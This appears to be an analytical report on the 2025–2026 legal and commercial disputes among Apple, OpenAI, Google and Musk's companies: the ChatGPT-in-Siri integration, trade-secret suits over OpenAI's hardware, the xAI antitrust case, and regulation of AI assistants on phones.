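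Apple's failure would probably be the hardest part to prove. A clause that required Apple to advertise ChatGPT, or to put it in particular apps, would give OpenAI a good case, but a vague promise to support the feature would not. Apple's reported comparison with its Safari deal might not count, because large commercial contracts usually state that they replace anything the negotiators said beforehand. The executive who told Bloomberg that Apple had asked for a "leap of faith" didn't help either, because the remark suggests that OpenAI didn't have the details in writing.

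OpenAI could also rely on the duty of good faith that California law reads into every contract, which bars each side from depriving the other of the deal's benefits. Courts are reluctant to use that duty to create new obligations or override a freedom the contract expressly grants. Apple would very likely reply that it had kept control of its own product and that OpenAI had accepted a deal with no guaranteed revenue. It could add that it had good reason to leave ChatGPT off by default, since using it sends people's questions to another company.

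Even if OpenAI proved a breach, it would have to show with reasonable certainty how many more people would have subscribed if Apple had kept its promises. That is difficult for a new kind of feature with no earlier sales to compare it with.

No breach notice or lawsuit over the integration had become public by the end of November, though OpenAI may have sent a notice privately. The New York Times suggested that the threat could be a negotiating tactic as Apple began working with OpenAI's competitors, and the lack of public action afterwards is consistent with that. But by July OpenAI had a much bigger legal problem with Apple, which could also explain why it didn't pursue the integration dispute.

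### OpenAI's devices

In May 2025, OpenAI bought io, the company Jony Ive had founded with other former Apple executives. One of them, Tang Tan, became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. He had spent 24 years at Apple and had led product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch. A startup called iyO soon sued over the similar name, and a judge barred OpenAI from using the io brand until a hearing, NewsNation reported in *AI device startup that sued OpenAI and Jony Ive is now suing*.

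OpenAI has said little about the products, though it confirmed in November 2025 that it had its first prototypes. A July 2026 TechCrunch headline, linked in Tsai's *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (2026), described the first device as "reportedly a screenless speaker that can move". Reuters' *OpenAI Countersues Apple For Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November court filing referred more broadly to personal electronic devices that could "outcompete Apple on what Apple views as its own turf".

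A speaker would compete with the HomePod, a minor Apple product. The larger threat would be to the iPhone, if people started using OpenAI's device for things they now do on their phones. OpenAI could also make ChatGPT the default on its own device, so users wouldn't have to turn it on in Settings and OpenAI wouldn't have to pay Apple a commission.

Apple and OpenAI were competing for engineers and factories long before OpenAI had any hardware to sell. By Apple's count, more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI. OpenAI had also arranged to work with Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and with Luxshare and Goertek, which supply Apple with components. Both companies' lawsuits are largely about these former employees and suppliers.

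### Apple's trade-secret suit

On 10 July 2026, Apple (2026) filed a 41-page complaint in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Jose. The defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, OpenAI's main company, io Products, Tan, and an engineer named Chang Liu.

Four of the six claims rely on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company can break the law by acquiring such information through improper means, such as theft, or by using it knowing that someone obtained it that way. The other two claims are that Liu and Tan broke agreements they signed as Apple employees.

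Apple's main allegations, none of which a court has ruled on, are these:

- **Files.** Liu left Apple for OpenAI on 22 January 2026 and kept a work laptop. In February he discovered that a bug still let him into Apple's file storage, which he told a colleague there was "so funny". Over several weeks he downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests circuit boards.
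- **Job interviews.** Tan asked candidates who still worked at Apple about unreleased products, using Apple's secret code names, and told them to bring "Actual parts" for "show and tell". He and his colleagues also gave recruits an internal Apple document describing the security checks on departing staff.
- **A supplier.** OpenAI had one of Apple's partners carry out a secret metal-finishing process for it, after misleading the partner into thinking that Apple had given permission.

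Most of the evidence Apple describes comes from its own laptops and systems. It shows in detail what people allegedly did on them, but Apple writes that it has "virtually no visibility" into what happened inside OpenAI. The metal finish is the only part of an OpenAI product that the complaint identifies as using a stolen secret. Apple expects to find more through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

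Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of a competitor's employees is legal in California, but that OpenAI would have a problem if the employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them. OpenAI might also argue that Apple waited too long, letting it spend two years on a hardware programme before trying to stop it. A lawyer quoted in IAM's *Apple's trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene* (2026) thought this defence was very weak, partly because the delay is measured afresh from each new act of misuse.

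Apple is asking for a jury trial, damages, and extra damages for deliberate theft. It also wants court orders that would make OpenAI return the information and stop using it. Those orders could hurt OpenAI more than the damages, because OpenAI might have to redesign a device close to production if it turned out to contain Apple's secrets.

### OpenAI's public reply

OpenAI first said it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". On 3 August it published a longer reply, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), along with some of Liu's messages and emails between lawyers.

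The emails concern Apple's claim that it had written to OpenAI in February and that OpenAI "never responded". Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, did write to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, on 23 February. A few minutes later Gross sent Chang a second email by mistake, thanking him for a phone call that had been with a former Apple employee named Wang. Chang complained to Apple's in-house lawyers that Gross was lying about the call, and Gross apologised the next day.

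So Apple was wrong to say that OpenAI hadn't responded, and OpenAI is right that Apple didn't follow up before suing five months later. However, the subject line of the first email referred to former Apple employees at OpenAI "retaining" confidential information. Heisler (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Back At Apple Over Trade Secret Lawsuit*, understood OpenAI to be saying that it didn't know about Apple's concerns until the suit. OpenAI's own emails indicate that it knew about the general concern in February, though perhaps not the specific allegations.

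The messages help Liu to some extent. They show that from January until March, former colleagues at Apple asked him about old decisions and where to find files, and he answered. Apple had acknowledged some of this contact in its court motion, which Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple's Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quoted. But nobody in the published messages asks Liu to log in to Apple's storage and download files, which is what Apple accuses him of doing. In March, a person who had been added to a group conversation called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave.

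OpenAI said that Tan had always told staff not to use other companies' confidential information. Heisler pointed out that the post didn't mention the metal-finishing allegation.

### What the judge has done so far

In August, Apple asked Judge Edward Davila for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would stop OpenAI from using the disputed information until the trial. OpenAI asked him to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple had never properly identified its secrets and that OpenAI was building something "entirely new and different from anything at Apple", according to MacRumors (2026). Apple replied that these were disputes about facts, which the court should settle after discovery.

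On 31 August OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making" and blamed Apple's "sloppy procedures", as Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) reported. This could be a real defence, because the law protects secrets only if their owner has taken reasonable steps to guard them. If former employees often kept access to Apple's files, as OpenAI claims, Apple's precautions may look less reasonable. Apple says the bug behind this access was rare and that it fixed it quickly. Also on 31 August, Apple accused OpenAI of destroying evidence.

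On 13 October, Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to answer a limited set of requests for records early and allowed Apple to question three individuals and a company representative under oath. He granted only part of what Apple had requested, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). He called Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*, but he hasn't decided whether anyone destroyed evidence.

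At a hearing the next day, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues. It also agreed to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026).

Each side could overstate this. A company can easily promise not to use something it doesn't have, and OpenAI says it doesn't have Apple's trade secrets. AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets it seemingly admits* (2026) nevertheless treated the promise as close to a confession. Apple later said that OpenAI had "already been ordered" to stop, whereas Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, described the agreement as voluntary. Both descriptions would be fair if the judge turned the agreement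 into an order. His remark is still good news for Apple, since judges normally grant such injunctions only to a party that seems likely to win at least part of its case, but the remark isn't a finding that OpenAI stole anything.

Davila has set the trial for 19 July 2027, according to *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle* (Sellers, 2026).

### OpenAI's counterclaims

OpenAI filed counterclaims against Apple in the same case on 27 November. *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they rest on federal trade-secret law, interference with contracts, and California's unfair competition law.

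OpenAI's trade-secret claim closely resembles Apple's, with the roles reversed. OpenAI says that a former Apple employee worked at OpenAI for six months, left in June 2026 and returned to Apple. AFP's *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft* reported that he allegedly sent dozens of documents about a prototype to his personal phone numbers and presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff in July, "at Apple's request". Apple sued OpenAI over its own trade secrets that same month. When OpenAI first raised the matter in October, it cited more than 100 files. Apple responded that it had searched for OpenAI's confidential information, found none, and asked for more details so it could keep looking.

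OpenAI also accuses Apple of making suppliers reveal what work they do for OpenAI and which employees do it. It says one supplier moved OpenAI's production to a night shift and another dropped planned work "because of threats from Apple". The filing doesn't name the suppliers, so outsiders can't check these accounts. Suppliers that depend on Apple may not want to confirm them, even if they are true. Apple says its contracts forbid partners to use certain processes and facilities for anyone else, so it may be entitled to ask some questions.

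The counterclaims also target how Apple treats employees who leave. OpenAI is challenging a clause that bars them from recruiting former colleagues for a year. It also alleges that Apple encourages staff to mix work files with their personal iCloud accounts, which lets Apple accuse them of theft when they leave. Daring Fireball had independently called Apple's use of iCloud for work unusual. Mixed accounts could explain why a former employee still had some old files, but not why Liu would have downloaded dozens of files after leaving.

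In *OpenAI files counterclaims against Apple in hardware secrets case*, Gupta (2026) reported a further objection that Apple's case relies on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages. Apple says it found the messages on its own laptops. It also cites server logs, so its evidence of the downloads may not depend on the messages.

Apple called the counterclaims "a transparent attempt to distract" from its own suit. On the same day, OpenAI withdrew its motion to dismiss that suit and gave no reason.

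### Did the Gemini deal cause the break?

Apple and OpenAI already had two other sources of conflict, so the Gemini deal did not necessarily cause the threat or the lawsuits, even though it came before them.

| Possible cause | When it began | What it explains | What it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappointing subscriptions | January 2025, when OpenAI lowered its forecast | The breach-of-contract threat | Apple's suit |
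| Rival hardware | May 2025, when OpenAI bought io | Apple's suit and OpenAI's counterclaims | OpenAI's complaints about Siri |
| Apple's choice of Google | Reported in November 2025, announced in January 2026 | Possibly the timing of the threat, and why the companies had less to lose by fighting | What either dispute is about |

The first two causes overlap, since OpenAI's disappointment with Siri probably made building its own device more attractive. But that disappointment can't have been the original reason for the device. Tan told Apple in late 2023 that he was leaving, according to Fortune (2026), and helped found io in 2024, before OpenAI had any results from Siri.

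Hardware is the best explanation for the lawsuits. Apple's complaint doesn't mention Google or Gemini, and it mentions the ChatGPT agreement only to say, in a footnote, that it "is not at issue here". Apple has an interest in keeping the agreement and the suit separate, because a jury might otherwise see the suit as retaliation for OpenAI's threat in May. But Gross's email shows that Apple was already looking into former employees in February, so the threat can't have started the investigation, though it may have affected when Apple sued.

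Apple would have had the same reasons to sue over Liu and Tan if it had chosen Anthropic instead of Google, or finished Siri with its own models. If OpenAI had never gone into hardware, it would have had no device that Apple's secrets could help it build, though it might still have threatened to sue over Siri.

The Gemini deal probably gave both companies less reason to hold back. Once Apple had another supplier, it could risk a fight with OpenAI without endangering its plans for Siri, and OpenAI had less hope of a larger role on the iPhone. If OpenAI had supplied the model behind Siri, it might have complained more quietly about the integration, and Apple might have tried harder to settle its concerns in private. The rivalry could also have contributed to the deal, if OpenAI's hardware plans were part of the reason Apple preferred Google.

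Neither company has ended the ChatGPT integration over these disputes. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) noted in July that they were still partners on it, and Apple kept it in iOS 27.

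## August 2025 to late 2026: courts and regulators on who gets a place on the phone

Almost a year before Apple sued OpenAI, the two companies were defending the ChatGPT integration together. On 25 August 2025, Elon Musk's social media company, X Corp., and his AI company, xAI (now SpaceXAI), sued them both in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. Musk's companies argued that the integration broke American competition law because ChatGPT's place in Siri was so valuable and was closed to everyone else. OpenAI has since argued that the same place was worth very little. The case therefore bears on how much OpenAI had to lose when Apple chose Gemini.

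### The claim that Siri was closed to rivals

X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Apple has a monopoly in US smartphones, with 65% of the market, and that OpenAI has one in generative AI chatbots, with 80% or more. It puts the share of Musk's chatbot, Grok, at a few percent. The claims rest mainly on the Sherman Act, as JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* explained. Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 forbids monopolising a market by unfair means. A large market share is legal in itself, so Musk's companies have to show that Apple and OpenAI did something unlawful to protect their shares.

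They point to the 2024 agreement. ChatGPT was the only chatbot built into the iPhone, so only OpenAI received prompts from Siri, Writing Tools and the camera. A chatbot improves as its developer trains it on more prompts, and a better chatbot attracts more people, who send more prompts. Companies shut out of the iPhone would fall behind in this cycle and find it harder to raise money.

Apple's supposed motive was fear of "super apps", which combine messaging, payments, shopping and other services. If one app did most of what people need, they could run it on a cheaper phone. X wants to turn its app into a super app with Grok built in.

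Musk's companies also argued that the deal made little commercial sense unless it was meant to exclude rivals. OpenAI charges other businesses to build ChatGPT into their products, but let Apple have it for free. Apple gave up the commission it could have earned from other chatbots. But the deal has more ordinary explanations, since OpenAI hoped to gain subscribers and Apple needed a stopgap quickly.

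The complaint is stronger on the question of why Apple stopped at one chatbot. Grok already had a standard way for other software to send it requests, and Motorola had offered its customers several AI tools. Musk's company says it "sought an integration" with Apple Intelligence and was refused, according to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025).

Musk's companies also allege that Apple favoured ChatGPT in its App Store rankings, kept X and Grok out of its "Must-Have Apps" list and was slow to approve Grok's updates. These allegations matter because iPhone owners could always download Grok. If Apple treated it fairly in the App Store, being left out of Siri would have done it much less harm.

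### How Siri became 55% of the market

According to X Corp. and xAI, people worldwide made 1.5 billion Siri requests a day in 2024, more than all the prompts sent to generative AI chatbots. Sole access to Siri therefore gave ChatGPT access to "up to 55 percent" of all potential chatbot prompts.

The complaint doesn't include the calculation, but it's easy to reconstruct. If 1.5 billion Siri requests are 55% of the total, the total is about 2.7 billion, which leaves 1.2 billion for chatbots. OpenAI said in December 2024 that ChatGPT was handling about a billion messages a day. If that was 80% of the market, all chatbots together handled 1.25 billion. So the estimate seems to add all Siri requests worldwide to all chatbot prompts, then count every Siri request as ChatGPT's.

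Musk's companies needed to show that the deal closed off a large share of the market, because American courts seldom condemn an exclusive deal that closes off less than about 30 to 40%. The 55% figure is well above that.

OpenAI answered that only a "fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of Siri requests could reach ChatGPT. Many requests came from devices that couldn't run Apple Intelligence, and many of the rest came from people who hadn't turned ChatGPT on. Of those that remained, many were to set a timer or call somebody, which Siri handled itself.

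Neither company has published the real fractions. If 15% of phones were suitable and 10% of their owners turned ChatGPT on, as in the earlier subscription estimate, those users would have made 22.5 million of Siri's 1.5 billion daily requests. If Siri passed on half of those, a generous assumption, ChatGPT would have received about 11 million prompts a day, or less than 1% of all chatbot prompts. For Siri to account for even 30% of chatbot prompts, it would have had to pass on more than 500 million requests a day, over a third of everything people asked it.

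The same fractions would have applied to Grok. If Apple had let it into Siri on the same terms, Grok too would have needed a recent phone, an owner willing to look in Settings and a question that Siri couldn't answer. Musk's companies can reply that they wrote "potential" prompts, and they would be right that a case about exclusion concerns the business rivals had no chance to compete for, even if the favoured company made poor use of its position. By that measure, Grok's makers lost the chance to compete for 11 million prompts (or whatever the true figure was), far fewer than 1.5 billion.

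The complaint's definition of the market causes another problem. To show that chatbots are a separate market, Musk's companies wrote that tools without generative AI are not reasonable substitutes for them. But Siri in 2024 worked almost entirely without generative AI, so most of the 1.5 billion requests fell outside the market as the complaint defines it.

The training argument is also weaker than it looks, because Apple's terms stop OpenAI from training on requests that people make without a ChatGPT account. The growing number of suitable phones does help Musk's companies' case, since a minor advantage in 2025 could have become a major one by 2028. That would be a decent reason for a court to order Apple to open Siri to other chatbots, but a weaker reason to award the "billions in damages" the companies wanted for harm already done.

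### Fort Worth

On 30 September 2025, Apple and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. Apple's lawyers called the agreement "expressly not exclusive" and wrote that everyone knew Apple meant to add other chatbots (Dawn's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk’s suit over AI competition*). MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal* (2025) took this as a probable reference to Gemini and reported that the lawyers also called the alleged chain of harm "speculation on top of speculation". OpenAI accused Musk of presenting a "business grievance" as a legal claim (MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025)).

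Apple's point about exclusivity is strong but not conclusive. A contract without an exclusivity clause can still work as an exclusive deal, for example if its payments make it too costly to deal with anyone else. Nobody has reported such a term here, and Apple had turned down OpenAI's request for two years of exclusivity. Without such a term, the remaining objection is that Apple chose not to add Grok. US law generally lets companies choose their business partners, even when the choice hurts somebody.

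The judge, Mark Pittman, seemed unhappy to have the case. In October he told the companies that if they liked litigating in Fort Worth so much, they ought to move their headquarters there, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*. But he kept the case, and on 13 November he refused to dismiss it and gave no explanation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025).

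In his order, which 9to5Mac reprinted, Pittman added that the issues were better suited to summary judgment and that he was not expressing a view on the merits. Summary judgment comes later, after both sides have exchanged evidence, and lets a judge decide a case without a trial if the important facts aren't really in dispute. On a motion to dismiss, the judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. Pittman could hardly have settled whether the deal was exclusive at that stage, so his refusal to dismiss the case is little indication of who is right.

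In May 2026 OpenAI told the court that Musk was refusing to take part in the exchange of evidence. By OpenAI's count, more than two months after the deadline his companies had produced only ten emails he had written and two of his text conversations (MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026)).

### The settlement that OpenAI can't see

On 14 September 2026, the day Apple released iOS 27, Musk's companies asked Pittman to dismiss their claims against Apple. They gave no reasons and said they would continue their case against OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *Musk’s X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026).

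OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the terms, which it said might undermine the remaining claims against it (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). Pittman had Apple and SpaceXAI give him the agreement to read privately (Law360, *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). He then ruled that it wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI and that OpenAI couldn't see it (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

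OpenAI was probably hoping for good evidence that the ChatGPT agreement had never prevented Apple from putting Grok into Siri, such as a promise from Apple to do so. The ruling makes it less likely that such a clause exists, though a judge could also think that a promise made in 2026 is weak evidence about a contract from 2024.

Money was probably another reason. In a US antitrust conspiracy case, each defendant can be liable for all the damages, which the court triples. The court subtracts whatever the other defendants paid to settle, but a defendant who loses can't make them contribute more. So if Musk's companies win, OpenAI could owe the whole sum, minus a settlement amount it doesn't know, for an arrangement that Apple proposed and largely controlled.

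But the settlement may also have made the case harder to win. Apple decided which chatbots Siri could use and allegedly turned Grok away, so OpenAI can now tell a jury that it had no power over whether Grok was included. Musk's companies would have to show that Apple excluded Grok because of something it had agreed with OpenAI, and Apple is no longer a defendant.

### The claims that remain

OpenAI asked for summary judgment on 23 September, relying partly on its evidence that few people used ChatGPT through Siri. It also noted that its market share fell while the integration was running, but this is weak evidence that Siri didn't help ChatGPT.

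The falling share is more useful as an answer to the complaint's predictions. X Corp. and xAI wrote in August 2025 that rivals had "little hope" of catching up and that OpenAI no longer needed to put much effort into innovation. A little over three months later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in response to Gemini 3.

A falling share also weakens the claim that OpenAI has a monopoly, though a small fall weakens it less than a large one. A company that slips from 80% to 75% may still be able to keep competitors out, but courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with half the market or less.

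Google has Android and Meta has its own enormous apps, so their growth may show only that companies with other ways to reach users could do without Siri. Grok's growth is harder for the plaintiffs to explain, because Grok is the product they say the arrangement held back.

No ruling on summary judgment had become public by early December 2026. OpenAI's page about its disputes with Musk lists victories including a California jury's verdict, a dismissal by a federal court in the same state and a decision by Brazil's competition regulator to dismiss one of his complaints, but the Texas case isn't among them. If Pittman rules for OpenAI, the case ends unless Musk's companies appeal, but if he rules against it, the remaining claims can go to trial.

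### What the Gemini deal did to the case

In January 2026 Apple gave Google a bigger role in Siri than OpenAI had ever had. This is hard to reconcile with a supposed scheme in which Apple and OpenAI protected each other's monopolies and shared the proceeds, especially now that the two companies are suing each other. At the least, it shows that the ChatGPT agreement left Apple free to work with one of OpenAI's main competitors.

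However, Musk's companies were suing over a different place on the phone from the one Google got. They wanted people to be able to choose Grok by name. In December 2026, two years after the release of ChatGPT in Siri, ChatGPT was still the only outside chatbot with that position. Apple hadn't yet launched Extensions, the system that would let in the other chatbots its lawyers had promised in 2025.

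The timing of the Gemini deal is another reason to doubt that it settles the matter. Apple and Google announced it 13 months after ChatGPT went into Siri, and Siri AI took another eight months to reach the public, so the deal couldn't restore any prompts that rivals lost during 2025.

Apple's earlier talks with other AI companies are better evidence. Apple was discussing Gemini's chatbot as another option for Siri within days of announcing the ChatGPT integration, and in 2025 it asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to train models for it. Those talks took place during the period of the alleged harm, and they suggest that competitors could bid for a place in Siri even while ChatGPT was the only chatbot there. They don't show that Grok could, since Musk's company isn't among the reported bidders.

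The Gemini deal also changed Grok's competition on the iPhone. Siri AI now answers many of the questions that the old Siri might have passed to ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's position shuts rivals out of less of the market than it did. An iPhone owner who never opens Grok today is more likely to be using Siri. Google apparently doesn't receive those people's prompts, so the cycle at the centre of the Texas complaint doesn't operate for Google either. Musk would need a different legal theory to turn his January protest about Google's power into a lawsuit.

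### What Google may agree with phone makers

The search monopoly case sets the rules for Google. Judge Amit Mehta issued his remedies in September 2025. By then the case was partly about AI, and he wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to chatbots.

Mehta let Google keep paying partners to carry its products, but he restricted the terms. Google can't stop a partner from offering a competing search engine, browser or AI product. It can't require a phone maker to take the Gemini app in order to get the Play Store, its app store for Android, and it can't make payments for one of its apps depend on the partner also taking another. In December 2025 he also limited agreements that make a Google product the default to one year, so competitors can bid every year.

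Mehta defined AI products broadly, to include any feature or tool that uses a generative model. This raises the question of whether the Gemini deal, which Apple and Google announced five weeks later as a "multi-year" collaboration, counted as a default agreement. If it did, it would have broken the one-year limit on the day they signed it.

The Gemini deal probably doesn't fall under the limits in Mehta's judgment. Those limits concern how Google gets its own products in front of users, while in this deal Apple is the buyer and the product is Siri. The companies also described the agreement in public barely a month after the judgment, which suggests that their lawyers thought it was safe. But no court has ruled on the question, and someone could argue that the model behind an assistant is the real default, whatever name is on the screen.

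| Arrangement between Google and Apple | Do the limits apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google as the default search engine in Safari | Yes | Google may pay, for a year at a time, and Apple stays free to offer others |
| The Gemini app installed on new iPhones | Yes | Google may pay, but can't keep ChatGPT off the phone |
| The Gemini chatbot as an option inside Siri | Very probably | Google can't require Apple to remove ChatGPT |
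| Gemini models beneath Siri AI | Probably not | The contract can run for several years |

The licence could still conflict with the judgment, depending on its terms. A clause forbidding Apple to offer ChatGPT would go against the judgment's purpose and very likely its wording, though the deal is reportedly not exclusive. A discount on Gemini in return for keeping Google in Safari would be harder to judge. It would link two Google products, which Mehta was trying to prevent, but his rules mostly cover apps and their placement, not a model that Apple builds into Siri. Nobody has reported such a discount.

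Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, which would also end the restrictions. It could then try to buy an exclusive position for the Gemini app, which OpenAI has good reason to fear. Federal and state enforcers want to end the payments that Mehta allowed. Apple could still pay Google for Gemini, since the ban would cover only payments from Google. But Apple would lose its $20 billion a year from Safari, and it might then try harder to get income from AI companies that want a place on the iPhone.

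### Europe's unused rule

The European Union wouldn't need to prove a conspiracy, because its Digital Markets Act puts ongoing duties on the largest technology companies, known as gatekeepers, for each service that the European Commission designates. Virtual assistants are one of the ten kinds of service the act lists. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026) observed that Europe had written a rule for the argument in the Texas case before anyone made it. As of September 2026, the Commission had never designated a virtual assistant.

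Designating Siri would matter to OpenAI because the act would then require Apple to show people a list of the main assistants available the first time they used Siri. Apple would have to let them pick their iPhone's default from that list, which is more than OpenAI ever got from Apple.

A service normally comes under the act when it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The Commission can also designate a smaller service if an investigation finds that businesses depend on it to reach their customers, as it did with iPadOS, the iPad's operating system. Constantin reported that European broadcasters asked the Commission in March 2026 to designate smart television systems and assistants including Siri in the same way. Broadcasters have an interest in this because people increasingly find programmes by asking for them aloud.

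In a review of the act published on 28 April, the Commission found the law "well-suited" to the rise of AI and saw no need to amend it or add AI as a new category. The Commission could still designate Siri, because assistants are already a category, but a chatbot such as ChatGPT comes under the act only if it fits one of the existing categories.

Some of these rules already apply to Apple's assistant because the Commission designated the iPhone's operating system in 2023. Apple has to give other companies free access to the iOS hardware and software features that its own services use. If Siri AI can read the screen or take actions inside apps, a competitor can ask for the same abilities. This duty is probably why Apple decided to keep Siri AI off European iPhones. Apple attributes the delay to the law, which would allow it to release Siri AI if it gave rivals equivalent access. Apple says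 that access would put users' privacy at risk.

So far, the act has kept a competitor to the ChatGPT app off iPhones in the EU without giving ChatGPT a better place on them. A designation would be slow to change this. The iPadOS investigation took almost eight months, and Apple then had six more to comply. At that pace, if the Commission had begun investigating Siri in December 2026, Europeans would get to choose their default assistant in early 2028.

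## 2026: the contest among AI companies to be built into devices

Unless a regulator makes Apple offer a choice of assistants, each AI company has to arrange its own access to the iPhone. Google owns Android and can build its assistant into that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have no phone operating system, so they need either a deal with a device maker or people who will install an app.

In January 2026 Kahn and Nolan predicted that OpenAI might find it harder to add users without built-in distribution through Apple. By September OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, 50% more than a year earlier. ChatGPT's share of chatbot use fell in 2026, but that fall was measured before Apple released Siri AI.

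### How each company reaches people

The table lists each company's main routes and a recent measure of its size. OpenAI's figure comes from its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's comes from the October results of its parent company, Alphabet, which Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, compared with those of earlier quarters. Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use, estimated the other figures. Digital Today (2026) reported those for Anthropic and Perplexity, and Mendes (2026) reported Meta's in *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days*.

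| Company | Comes with a device | People have to seek it out | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini on Android phones, including Samsung's; technology beneath Siri AI, without Google's name | The Gemini app on iPhones | Over 1 billion monthly users of the Gemini app |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT in Siri, off until the owner turns it on | The ChatGPT app and website; Dots, its personal agents | 1.2 billion weekly users |
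| Anthropic | No released feature on iPhones | The Claude app and website | 245 million monthly users in May 2026 |
| Meta | Meta AI in its own smart glasses | The Muse agent, which Meta can promote in its social apps | 10 million US downloads of Muse in 40 days |
| Amazon | Alexa on its own Echo speakers | The Alexa app on phones | No comparable figure |
| Perplexity | No released feature on iPhones | Its app and website | Under 5% of chatbot users in May 2026 |

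In December 2025, 87.4% of Gemini's app users were on Android rather than Apple devices, compared with 62.5% of Claude's, according to *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026). Geography could explain part of the gap, because iPhones are most common in rich countries, but Google also has the advantage of including Gemini with Android phones.

Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) reported over 750 million monthly users for the Gemini app at about the same time. If one in eight of them used an Apple device, that would be roughly 95 million people, a small fraction of the 1.5 billion iPhone users that Kahn and Nolan counted. This estimate ignores people who use Gemini on the web. The Gemini deal doesn't directly fix this weakness, because someone who uses Siri AI never opens Google's app or sees its name.

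Google can also show AI answers under its own name on an iPhone, through the search page that opens from Safari. The research firm Comscore found that AI Overviews, which are summaries written by Google's AI, appeared in 39.4% of Google searches on desktop computers in June 2026, up from 25.8% in July 2025 (Guaglione, 2026, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*). These figures don't cover phones, but iPhone owners see the summaries too, without having to choose an AI product first.

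In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT earned more from in-app purchases than any other app in the world, overtaking TikTok for the first time, according to Sensor Tower data reported in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026). It also came first in the United States, Japan, Britain, France and Brazil. Apple and Google usually take a commission on such purchases, so ChatGPT's sales earn money for two of OpenAI's main rivals and give them a reason to keep ChatGPT on their phones.

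ChatGPT now also carries advertising. Its share of US digital advertising spending rose from under 0.2% to almost 0.5% in that quarter, by the same data. Unlike in 2024, OpenAI can now earn money from people who never subscribe, especially in its own app, where it controls what appears around the answer.

OpenAI is also trying to reach people without Apple's help. In September it introduced Dots, always-on personal agents that carry out tasks with little supervision (Scribner, 2026, *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference*). At first it offered them only on its Pro and Business Premium plans, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Fortune reported that on 2 December OpenAI opened them to people paying $20 a month. Dots can browse, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. If the user connects an email account directly, an agent can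 read it without going through Siri, though it presumably still can't see text messages that exist only on the phone.

At the same event, OpenAI introduced "sign in with ChatGPT", which lets subscribers use their plan's allowance inside the products of 16 partner companies. This distributes ChatGPT through other companies' software rather than the device, and Apple has much less control over it.

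iPhone owners can also do some of the placing themselves. Adorno (2026), in *Ditch Siri For These 5 iOS Compatible Alternatives*, explained that people can set the Action Button, a programmable button on the side of newer iPhones, to open ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or another assistant's app. ChatGPT is then one press away, with its full app and the user's old conversations, which is in some ways a better place than the one inside Siri. But the owner has to go into Settings to arrange it, and OpenAI has already found out how much a step like that can cost.

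Anthropic has grown quickly without such device deals. Claude's share of the prompts that Americans send to the main assistants rose from 2% in January 2026 to 11% in June, according to Comscore. Sensor Tower (2026) described Claude's growth as led by the web, where no phone maker controls what people open. Claude was also the eighth-highest-earning app worldwide in the third quarter.

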